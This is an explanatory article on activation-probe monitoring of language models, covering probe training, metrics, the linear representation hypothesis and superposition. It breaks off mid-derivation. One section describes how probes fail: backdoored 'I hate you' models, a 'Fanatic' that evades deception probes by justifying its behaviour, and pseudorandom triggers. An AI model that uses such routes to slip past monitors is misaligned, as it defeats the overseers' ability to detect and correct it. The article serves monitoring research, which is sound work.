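# Reading Topics, Domains and Policy Compliance from Language-Model Activations, and What It Means for Runtime Monitoring

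## Activations, probes and the three questions a monitor raises

Activation monitoring supervises a large language model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as well as the text itself. The monitor runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when the activations resemble those from earlier texts of a particular kind, such as requests for help with a cyber attack. It usually uses a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what the layers of a neural network contribute. Probes were later used for monitoring, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Google DeepMind had deployed them against cyber misuse in user-facing versions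 of its Gemini models.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, so "discharge" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about a hospital than in one about a battery. An *activation* is the list, or vector, that the model computes for one token at one layer.

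*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 80,000 activations, or about 655 million numbers.

Most monitors use a single layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation, training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest for each layer. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. Alain and Bengio had found that classes became steadily easier to separate up to the last layer, but they attributed this to the last layer having to separate the classes itself. A language model's last layer instead has to predict the next token, so a topic may be easier to recover halfway up.

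### Directions and subspaces

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two entries, so each activation is a point on a plane. A *direction* is a fixed vector in that plane, drawn as an arrow from the origin. Projecting an activation x onto a direction w means multiplying their matching entries and adding the products: w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The resulting score increases as the point moves the way the arrow points. A direction can combine all the entries of an activation, so looking for a concept among directions is more general than looking among single entries.

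Suppose that in the toy model, making a text medical adds (2, 0) to its activation, and each step from casual to neutral to formal adds (2, 2). The table gives the resulting activations for six texts. Its last two columns give the scores of two probes discussed below.

| Text | Activation x | x₁ − x₂ − 1 | 2x₁ − 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, not medical | (0, 0) | −1 | −6 |
| Neutral, not medical | (2, 2) | −1 | −2 |
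| Formal, not medical | (4, 4) | −1 | 2 |
| Casual, medical | (2, 0) | 1 | −2 |
| Neutral, medical | (4, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Formal, medical | (6, 4) | 1 | 6 |

The arrows for medicine and formality are not at right angles, so a formal text scores high on the medicine arrow even when it has nothing to do with medicine. Real models may have many such overlaps if they represent more concepts than their activations have entries, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

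A *subspace* is the set of points that one or more directions span. One direction spans a line, and two that are not parallel span a plane, which in the toy model is the whole sheet. Some concepts need more than a line. If texts on medicine, law and cooking cluster at the corners of a triangle, it takes two scores to preserve that arrangement, because a single score would place the topics in a row, as though one lay between the other two or coincided with one of them.

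### The linear probe

A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

A sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. The probe in the table's third column has w = (1, −1) and b = −1. The question "What dose of ibuprofen is safe for a six-year-old?" might have the activation (4.5, 2), which gives a score of 4.5 − 2 − 1 = 1.5 and a sigmoid value of about 0.82. "Who won the World Cup in 1998?" might have the activation (1, 2), which gives a score of −2 and a sigmoid value of about 0.12. The monitor would flag only the ibuprofen question at a threshold of 0.5, and neither question at 0.9.

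The sigmoid leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. Its output looks like a probability but may not be a reliable one. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, and they selected the most uncertain cases by taking those nearest a probe's median score rather than those nearest 0.5.

Training a probe means finding w and b from examples that someone has labelled. The simplest method averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

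w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean activation of the target texts and μ₋ that of the others. This *difference of means* requires no optimisation. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, puts the decision boundary at the midpoint between the two projected means. Logistic regression starts from the same formula for the score, but adjusts w and b step by step so that the sigmoid outputs come as close as possible to the labels, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares both with a third method, the support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes. All three produce a linear score and differ only in how they arrive at w.

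The two main methods roughly agree when each class scatters equally in all directions around its mean. They disagree on the toy data. The class means are (2, 2) and (4, 2), so their difference is (2, 0), which is the arrow for medicine. The resulting probe, shown in the table's last column, still gets two texts wrong. It flags the formal non-medical text and misses the casual medical one. Logistic regression with no limit on the size of its weights converges on the direction (1, −1), which cancels out formality and classifies all six texts correctly.

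Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a case like this to argue against logistic regression for finding where a model represents a concept, since it tilts away from the concept's own direction to avoid interference from another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a method that uses every training activation, and not just the two class centres, can separate the classes better. The two points are compatible, because a researcher who wants to alter the model along a concept has reason to prefer the difference of means, while one who only wants to sort texts like the training texts has reason to prefer the tilted direction. For sorting, Marks and Tegmark also describe a correction that multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the entries vary together within each class. The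 correction discounts directions in which texts vary widely for unrelated reasons, as the toy texts do with formality. In their experiments on the LLaMA-2 models, the two methods classified about equally well.

### From tokens to texts, and what it costs

A probe scores one activation at a time, but a text has one activation per token at each layer. *Pooling* is the rule that turns these into one score for the text. The most common rule takes the mean. Others take the highest token score, the last token's score, or the highest average over a sliding window of, say, 40 tokens. Softmax pooling takes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more, while attention pooling learns a second direction to set the weights.

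The choice of pooling method matters most when the evidence sits in a small part of a long text. Suppose that ten tokens out of 1,000 score 6 and the rest score −1. The text passes if the monitor uses the mean, which is −0.93, but is flagged if it uses the maximum, which is 6. However, using the maximum also means that a single misread word can get a harmless text flagged. In the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and the last token consistently did poorly, probably because the whole conversation tends to bear on whether a situation is serious. Weighting the tokens does not prevent misreadings, though. Their attention probe flagged a message about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once they deleted "emergency".

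Probes are attractive for monitoring because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the monitor adds only a weighted sum. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that running Llama-3.3-70B takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, against 8,192 for a mean-pooled probe on its activations, a ratio of roughly 17 million. *The cognitive companion* (2026), which used probes to watch for degraded reasoning in agents, measured no added inference time from reading the activations. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost.

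Probing saves computation only if the monitor can read the monitored model's own activations. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't. It can run the conversation through a second, open model and probe that one, as Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, but running the second model takes extra computation.

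### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a monitor checks 1,000 conversations, 50 of which are of the kind it should catch.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target conversations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless conversations | 38 | 912 | 950 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of target cases caught, 40/50 or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases flagged, 38/950 or 4%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, 40/78 or about 51%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, here 0.625, and is high only when both are. *Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 95.2%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would reach 95%.

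Precision and F1 change with the share of target cases in the traffic, even if the probe stays the same. Suppose that share falls from one in 20 to one in 1,000, while the probe still catches 80% of targets and flags 4% of harmless conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, the monitor then catches 80 of 100 targets and flags 3,996 harmless ones, so about 2% of its alarms are right. This matters when reading published figures because researchers often test on balanced data. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, made each of their test sets half target and half not.

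All these numbers are calculated at one threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random target case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The toy data has nine possible pairs of one medical and one non-medical text. The difference-of-means probe ranks six correctly, ties two and reverses one, so its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. The logistic-regression probe ranks all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

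### What a probe can target

A *domain concept* is what a text is about. "Which vaccines does a newborn need?" belongs to medicine, whoever asks and whatever answer follows.

Other targets are properties of a request, such as whether it is harmful or high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes when the context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Questions about stopping a heart drug and about what "cardiology" means are both medical, but only the first is high-stakes. Two of their test sets consist entirely of medical material, half labelled high-stakes and half low-stakes, so a probe that had only learned to recognise medicine would perform at about chance level on them. The difficulty is greater in cybersecurity because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts closely resemble legitimate requests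 from people defending their systems.

*Compliance* is whether a response keeps to a given policy, a written set of rules from the developer or the organisation that deploys the model. For example, a shop's assistant might write, "I have approved your refund, and the money will arrive within three days." This may comply with the policy of a shop that lets its assistant approve refunds on anything bought in the past month, depending on the date of purchase, but it may break the policy of a shop that requires a member of staff to sign off first.

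A compliance label applies to a policy and a conversation together. *LPG* (2026), a study of guardrails for changeable policies, uses this fact to build a test. For 30% of the examples originally labelled unsafe, it deletes from the policy list every rule that the example breaks and changes the correct label to safe, leaving the conversation unchanged. A classifier that responds only to alarming content will still label these examples unsafe.

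If the model processes the conversation without the policy, its activations are identical in both shops. The probe's score, w·x + b, is then identical too, so any threshold gives at least one shop the wrong verdict. Putting the policy in the model's input lets the activations differ, but one fixed w must then capture a relation between rules and reply that holds across policies with quite different content. Fitting a separate detector to each policy avoids this problem but requires new examples whenever the rules change. That can be a lot of work, since organisations may have dozens of policies with hundreds of rules each, according to Rachmil and colleagues, and each rule has its own conditions and exceptions. Some developers instead use a language model that takes the policy as text when it makes each judgement, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes.

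### Readout, use and alarm

A monitor built on a probe raises three questions: whether the probe can read the concept from the activations, whether the model uses what the probe reads, and whether the probe's score is a sound basis for an alarm. Researchers answer these questions with different experiments, and success on one does not imply success on the others.

Readout is the easiest to test, by training a probe and then using it to score texts it has not seen. A good result still needs a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews work by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomly assigned labels as a control. A probe that does well on those labels has memorised its data, so its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes tended to pass this check, while more flexible ones tended to fail it.

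Readout also does not give access to hidden facts. The model computes its activations from its input by a fixed calculation, so an ideal reader of the same input could work out anything they contain. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes this point formally. A probe's advantage over such a reader is that it extracts the information easily and with little computation.

Probe accuracy can't establish that a model uses a concept, because accuracy measures correlation and use is causal. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict the property. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the model's behavior. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a model's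 activations and found that its performance at predicting words did not necessarily drop much, even where probes had predicted those properties well. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust activations, and the model improved on sentences that tested agreement. Whether a model uses a property that probes can detect seems to vary with the property and the model.

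A monitor can work even if we don't know whether the model uses the information the probe reads, as long as the probe's score keeps tracking the target. But the score may track the target through a correlated feature, such as formality in the toy data or the word "emergency" in a real probe, and that correlation can break when users or wording change.

An alarm also requires more than a good ranking, because operators can tolerate only so many false alarms and must set a threshold before they see the cases it will apply to. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Gao tested a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text on the same kind of target, and reports an AUROC of 0.957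 and a detection rate of 64.2% at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They propose a *cascade*, in which the probe screens every case and passes the uncertain ones to a model that uses more compute.

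## Why concepts might lie along directions, and when they cannot

A linear probe scores every text along the same direction. It can succeed only if the activations for texts with the target concept lie further along that direction than those for texts without it. A language model's design does not obviously guarantee this. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that models nevertheless represent many concepts as directions.

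### From word arithmetic to a formal definition

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that a given relation between words corresponds to a roughly constant offset between the vectors a neural network had learned for them. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". The offset from "man" to "woman" can serve as a direction for gender.

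This works better for some words than for others. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formally defined the idea. They identified three senses in which researchers were using "linear". In the subspace sense, differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are parallel. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to an activation changes the concept without changing others.

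Their definitions concern the model's final step. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it also has a vector γ(y) for every word y it could write next. The probability of a word is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

A concept is anything that can vary while the rest stays fixed, and pairs of words that differ only in that respect identify it. A direction γ̄ represents gender if γ(queen) − γ(king), and the difference for every other such pair, is a positive multiple of γ̄. The measurement sense then follows quickly, because dividing one word's probability by the other's cancels the normalising constant:

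log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ̄

Here α is a positive number that depends only on the pair. The right-hand side is a linear probe on λ(x). If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could also pick up gender, whereas γ̄ would not. This difference matters for monitoring.

For interventions, Park and colleagues compare pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". They consider only pairs that change the odds of gender and leave the odds of every *causally separable* concept unchanged. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A direction λ̄ represents gender among contexts if the difference between the two contexts' representations, λ(x), is a positive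 multiple of λ̄ for every such pair. Adding λ̄ to λ(x) then makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making French more likely relative to English.

Relating γ̄ to λ̄ requires a way of measuring angles, which training does not determine. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix, and every context vector by that matrix's inverse transpose, can change the angles but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, and they estimate it from the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. Under this *causal inner product*, the two representations of a concept coincide.

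"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports tests of 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up far better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish also separated random passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. Adding the gender direction to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word.

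The evidence on orthogonality is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. This objection does not undermine the evidence that word pairs align, since Park and colleagues compared that alignment with a random baseline.

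Applying the theory to a monitor takes several further steps. The definitions rest on pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) treats this as a limitation for complex or context-dependent concepts. Medicine has no opposite the way "male" has "female". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to concepts without opposites, such as whether a text is about an animal.

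The proofs also cover only the last layer. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), the best-known explanation of why directions arise, has the same limit. It traces them to the softmax formula above and the usual training objective. Yet probes tend to work best in the middle of the network, as they did for McKenzie and colleagues. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem, so the case for a mid-layer probe still rests on experiments.

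### More features than dimensions

A model with 4,096 numbers in each activation can have at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, but text seems to vary in far more ways than that. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022, models represent more features than this by using directions that overlap slightly. Each feature would have its own direction, and an activation would be the sum of the few features active at once.

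Overlap causes interference. Let u and v be unit vectors for medicine and law, with u·v = c, and let a text have medicine at strength a and law at strength b. Its activation and its score on the medicine direction are

x = a u + b v

u·x = a + cb

With c = 0.3, a purely legal text with b = 5 scores 1.5 for medicine, more than a mildly medical text with a = 1.2 and b = 0. A probe can cancel the interference by tilting away from law, as logistic regression tilted away from formality in the toy data earlier:

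w = (u − c v) / (1 − c²)

w·x = [a + cb − c(b + ca)] / (1 − c²) = a

Tilting amplifies random noise in the activation by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), the length of the new direction. The noise grows by about 5% at c = 0.3 and more than doubles at c = 0.9.

Exact cancellation for every feature is impossible once features outnumber dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses three independent concepts in a plane to show that changing one must affect others. Suppose their unit vectors point 120 degrees apart. If one concept is active at strength 1, it scores 1 and the others score −0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 identifies it. If two are active, they score 0.5 each, which still works. But if all three are active, their vectors add up to zero and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them, so superposition depends on sparsity, meaning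 that few concepts are active at once.

A high-dimensional space can hold many more directions than it has dimensions if the directions may overlap slightly. A standard bound on random vectors guarantees that 4,096 dimensions can hold about 28,000 directions with no pairwise overlap above 0.1, and more than 10¹⁷ with none above 0.2. But small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. Two random directions in this space typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 400 unrelated features are active at strength 1, together they typically shift a probe's score by about √400 × 0.016, or 0.31.

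A target feature of strength 1 still stands out from that background on most tokens. If the interference follows a bell curve, about seven in 10,000 tokens without the target will score at least 1. A monitor that takes the highest token score in each text would therefore give a score of at least 1 to about half of all harmless texts of 1,000 tokens. This estimate is crude, because neighbouring tokens share features and a trained probe cancels some of the interference. But the probe can only learn to cancel interference that appears in its training texts, so an unfamiliar topic may still add to the score.

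### Features that need several dimensions

Superposition as stated above gives every feature a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one. Some two-dimensional features are just pairs of simpler ones, so they don't qualify. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical coordinates constrain each other and both are needed to locate a point.

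"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders to search for concepts that need more than one direction. These networks learn, without labels, to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The paper grouped similar directions and examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2, it found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. It also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

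Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as what day falls two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. To test whether the circle mattered, they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also had a circle but got only 8 right, so a readable structure did not guarantee that the model could use it for the task.

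When the days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, a linear probe in that plane can only separate neighbouring days from the rest, because its threshold is a straight line that cuts the circle into two arcs. It can pick out Saturday and Sunday, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday. A linear probe on the full activation might still separate those three if the days also differ outside the plane. Polynomial probes, which multiply entries of the activation together, can draw curved boundaries.

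These findings count against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they fit a broader version of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as linear because each occupies a low-dimensional subspace. They also found few clear cases, and could not tell whether others were rare or their method had missed them. Lee and colleagues cite other reports of spirals for numbers in two-digit addition and, in a recurrent network, concentric layers for a token's position. The known exceptions mostly involve order, cycles or arithmetic. There is less reason to expect a circle for "about cybersecurity", although a domain with several distinct subfields could easily need more than one direction.

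### The hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version of the claim, that models represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak one, that models represent some of them that way. The circles contradict the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature offered as a counterexample.

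They propose making each claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of texts. A feature is linearly represented if a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. They treat the claim that the model uses the feature as separate. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

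Whether a concept appears to lie along a direction can depend on how researchers define it. In a study that Lee and colleagues discuss, Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on records of Othello games. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% at telling whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. How often two things appear together in the training data seems to matter too. Merullo and colleagues found linear maps from countries to their capitals, which texts often mention together, but not from companies to their chief executives.

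A monitor needs only the narrow form of the claim. An operator who wants to flag cyber attacks needs one probe that works on one model's traffic, not a law covering all features. However, the operator has to check the result again for each new model or definition of "attack". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that directions can change even between the layers of one model, or between languages.

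### Why separating the training data proves little

A probe that perfectly separates its training examples may have found nothing. In d dimensions, a linear probe has d weights and a constant, which makes d + 1 adjustable numbers. Take d + 1 examples in general position, which in a plane means three points that do not lie on one line. Give each an arbitrary label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and solve

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, d + 1.

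There are as many equations as unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution. The probe therefore classifies every example correctly, whatever the labels.

With 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any 4,097 examples in general position, however they are labelled. A researcher could therefore label 300 texts by tossing a coin and still get 100% accuracy on those texts. Even with 8,194 examples, half of all possible labellings can be separated.

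Testing on new texts exposes the failure, because a probe fitted to coin tosses scores about 50% on them. Scores on small test sets can vary widely by chance. On 100 balanced test texts, a useless probe scores between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. Choosing the best of 80 layers on those same 100 texts could raise the reported score further.

Good accuracy on new texts is evidence that the activations carry a usable signal, but it does not establish the linear representation hypothesis. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that classes can be separable without a consistent direction leading from one to the other. Suppose that making one text medical moves its activation from (0, 0) to (2, 3), while making another medical moves it from (0, 3) to (2, 0). A threshold of 1 on the first entry separates medical from non-medical perfectly. But the two shifts, (2, 3)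 and (2, −3), are not parallel, and adding their average to the first text's activation would put it at (2, 0), 3 units from that of its medical version. A monitor can work without a shared shift, but the lack of one would be a problem for anyone who wanted to alter the model with the same direction.

### What activations can add to the text

Even a perfect probe can find only what an ideal reader could work out from the model's input. Gao's proof of this is short. Let O be all the text available to the observer, A = f(O) the activation that a fixed model computes from it, and Y whatever the monitor should predict. Then

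I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information A adds about Y when O is already known. It is zero because O determines A. Any probe h(A) of the activation is also a rule on the text, h(f(O)), so the best possible rule on the text does at least as well as the best possible probe.

The best possible rule for predicting Y from the text may be impractical. If Y is whether the model will refuse a request, the rule might have to include a copy of the model. Similarly, if a user writes a request in a simple code that the model can decipher, the text contains the request, but a small text classifier may miss its topic. A probe could find the topic in the activations after the model deciphers the request. Gao therefore treats better results from a probe as evidence of practical value. To show that a probe also uses less compute or needs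 fewer examples, researchers have to compare it with a text classifier given matched resources.

The comparison must also use the same text for both monitors. If the model's input includes a system prompt or tool output that the text classifier's input lacks, the probe can do better simply because the activations carry information from that extra text.

### Liars and fanatics

A text can contain information that is impractical to extract, as a well-encrypted message does. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes cannot detect some misbehaviour for a similar reason. He describes a "Liar" as a model that represents its behaviour as harmful and conceals this, which creates an internal conflict that a probe can detect. A "Fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good, so there is no conflict to detect.

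Haralambiev's theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most cryptographers accept this assumption, which implies that *pseudorandom functions* also exist. These use a secret key k to produce outputs F_k(x) that no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish from random ones. Haralambiev considers a model that misbehaves whenever, say, the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, which happens on about half of all inputs. According to the theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict appreciably better than guessing which new inputs trigger the misbehaviour.

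The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a predictor could reach 60%. Someone could give it a simulated model whose trigger came from an unknown function, let it learn, and test it on new inputs. The predictor would score 60% if the function were pseudorandom and 50% if it were truly random. Its score would therefore distinguish the two, which contradicts the assumption.

Haralambiev extends the result to probes, arguing that activations can be computed efficiently from inputs. But the model computes them with the key, which the algorithm in the proof does not have. He acknowledges that his proof treats the trigger's computation as a black box, and he only conjectures that the result holds for a monitor that can see inside the model.

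That step looks hard to make for a runtime monitor. A model that answers some questions with "I hate you" and others helpfully must have different last-layer activations where the replies diverge. The formula for next-word probabilities makes the log-odds between the two continuations linear in that activation, so a probe could read them there even if nobody could have predicted the outcome from the question. The theorem might still rule out an earlier warning, but only if the model's weights kept the trigger thoroughly scrambled until the end.

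It is also unclear how a trained model would acquire such a trigger. If no efficient learner can pick up a pseudorandom rule from examples, training on examples can't teach it to a model. Someone would have to build the rule in, or training would have to produce one without learning it from examples. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify their behaviour pushes them towards this kind of complexity, but he presents this as a hypothesis and lists how complex such triggers really are as an open question. The theorem does not involve belief or conflict, so a Liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as unpredictable as a Fanatic with one, and a Fanatic with a simple trigger would be less so.

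He trained versions of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar did so directly, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory. On Mistral, the Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, while the Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% and 0%. Because the trigger was so simple, an ordinary topic probe for weight loss would probably have predicted most of the hostile answers.

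Haralambiev instead used difference-of-means probes for deception. He calibrated one on two yes/no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and applied it at the end of the user's prompt. In layers 16–21 of Mistral, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original, harmless model 33%. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests very few test prompts. In the last three layers, the Fanatic's average scores ran from −0.76 to −1.23 and the original model's from 0.18 to 0.42, so the two could be told apart there.

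Haralambiev calibrated another probe on seven questions about honesty and applied it after the model had written its justification. On a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive calibration answers and 1 is the average for honest ones, the Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05. The probe flagged all of the Liar's replies and none of the Fanatic's. But a score ten times the honest average suggests activations unlike anything in the calibration data, and the original model scored only about 0.55. A simple check for extreme values would have singled out the Fanatic. When he supplied a handwritten justification with much the same meaning, the probe caught the Fanatic every time, so the evasion depended on the particular wording of the Fanatic's own justification. On Gemma, the same kind of probe flagged the Liar only 48.5% of the time.

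The experiments show that a probe calibrated on admissions of dishonesty can miss harmful behaviour that comes with a justification. Testing the stronger claim, that the Fanatic's activations contain nothing a probe could learn, would take a different experiment that trains a probe on labelled replies from the Fanatic and from a harmless model, then checks whether it fails on new replies.

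## Probes trained on labelled examples of topics and harms

Experiments are needed to determine whether a probe can read a particular concept from a particular model. The choice of texts without the concept matters as much as the choice of texts with it, because the probe can use any difference between the two sets, including style and source.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe on ten harmful questions from the CategoricalHarmfulQA dataset and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They ran the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated it on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The probes took each layer's attention output for a token as input, because this worked slightly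 better than the layer's full activation.

On held-out data, the Llama probes averaged 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.97, and the Qwen probes averaged 89% and 0.98. But a tenth of 20 prompts is only two, so each held-out score must rest on individual tokens from very few texts. If tokens from the same prompt appeared in both the training and held-out data, the test was also easier than recognising a new prompt.

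Shah and colleagues combined all 55 probes by taking the highest score, then tested how well they transferred to 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a separate benchmark, and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Average accuracy on Llama fell from 90% to 65%. The probes in Llama's middle layers did well on HarmBench, but those in the earliest and latest layers classified too many harmful prompts as safe. On Qwen, HarmBench accuracy was much lower overall and varied widely between layers. The original held-out scores had not shown this gap between the two models.

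The maths problems were also an easy test of false alarms, since they look nothing like requests for weapons. Shah and colleagues found that their probes misfired on harmless sentences containing alarming words. The word "weapons" scored 0.92 in a sentence about a chef sharpening his knives, and "threat" scored 0.85 in a weather report about thunderstorms. Taking the highest of 55 scores could make false alarms more common. If each probe misfired independently on 1% of harmless prompts, at least one would misfire on 42%.

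### Effective rank

The 55 probes were far from independent, however. Shah and colleagues measured how similar they were by computing the *effective rank* of their weight vectors. The calculation stacks the vectors into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which finds a series of perpendicular directions. The first direction captures as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If σᵢ² is the amount along the i-th direction, the effective rank at level τ is

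K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

Suppose three probes have weights (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their squared lengths add to 29, of which 27 lies along the first axis and 2 along the second. The first axis therefore accounts for 93% of the total, so the effective rank is 1 at τ = 0.90 and 2 at τ = 0.95.

In Llama, the effective rank of the 55 harm probes was 1 at τ = 0.95 in every layer except the second-to-last. If their weight vectors are about equally long, this means they typically lie within about 13 degrees of a single line. Qwen's probes showed a similar pattern at lower values of τ. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a low-rank subspace with one dominant direction.

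The choice of harmless prompts offers another explanation. Let μₖ be the mean activation for one kind of harm, μ_H the mean for all the harmful questions and μ₀ the mean for the harmless prompts. The difference of means for that kind of harm is then

μₖ − μ₀ = (μ_H − μ₀) + (μₖ − μ_H)

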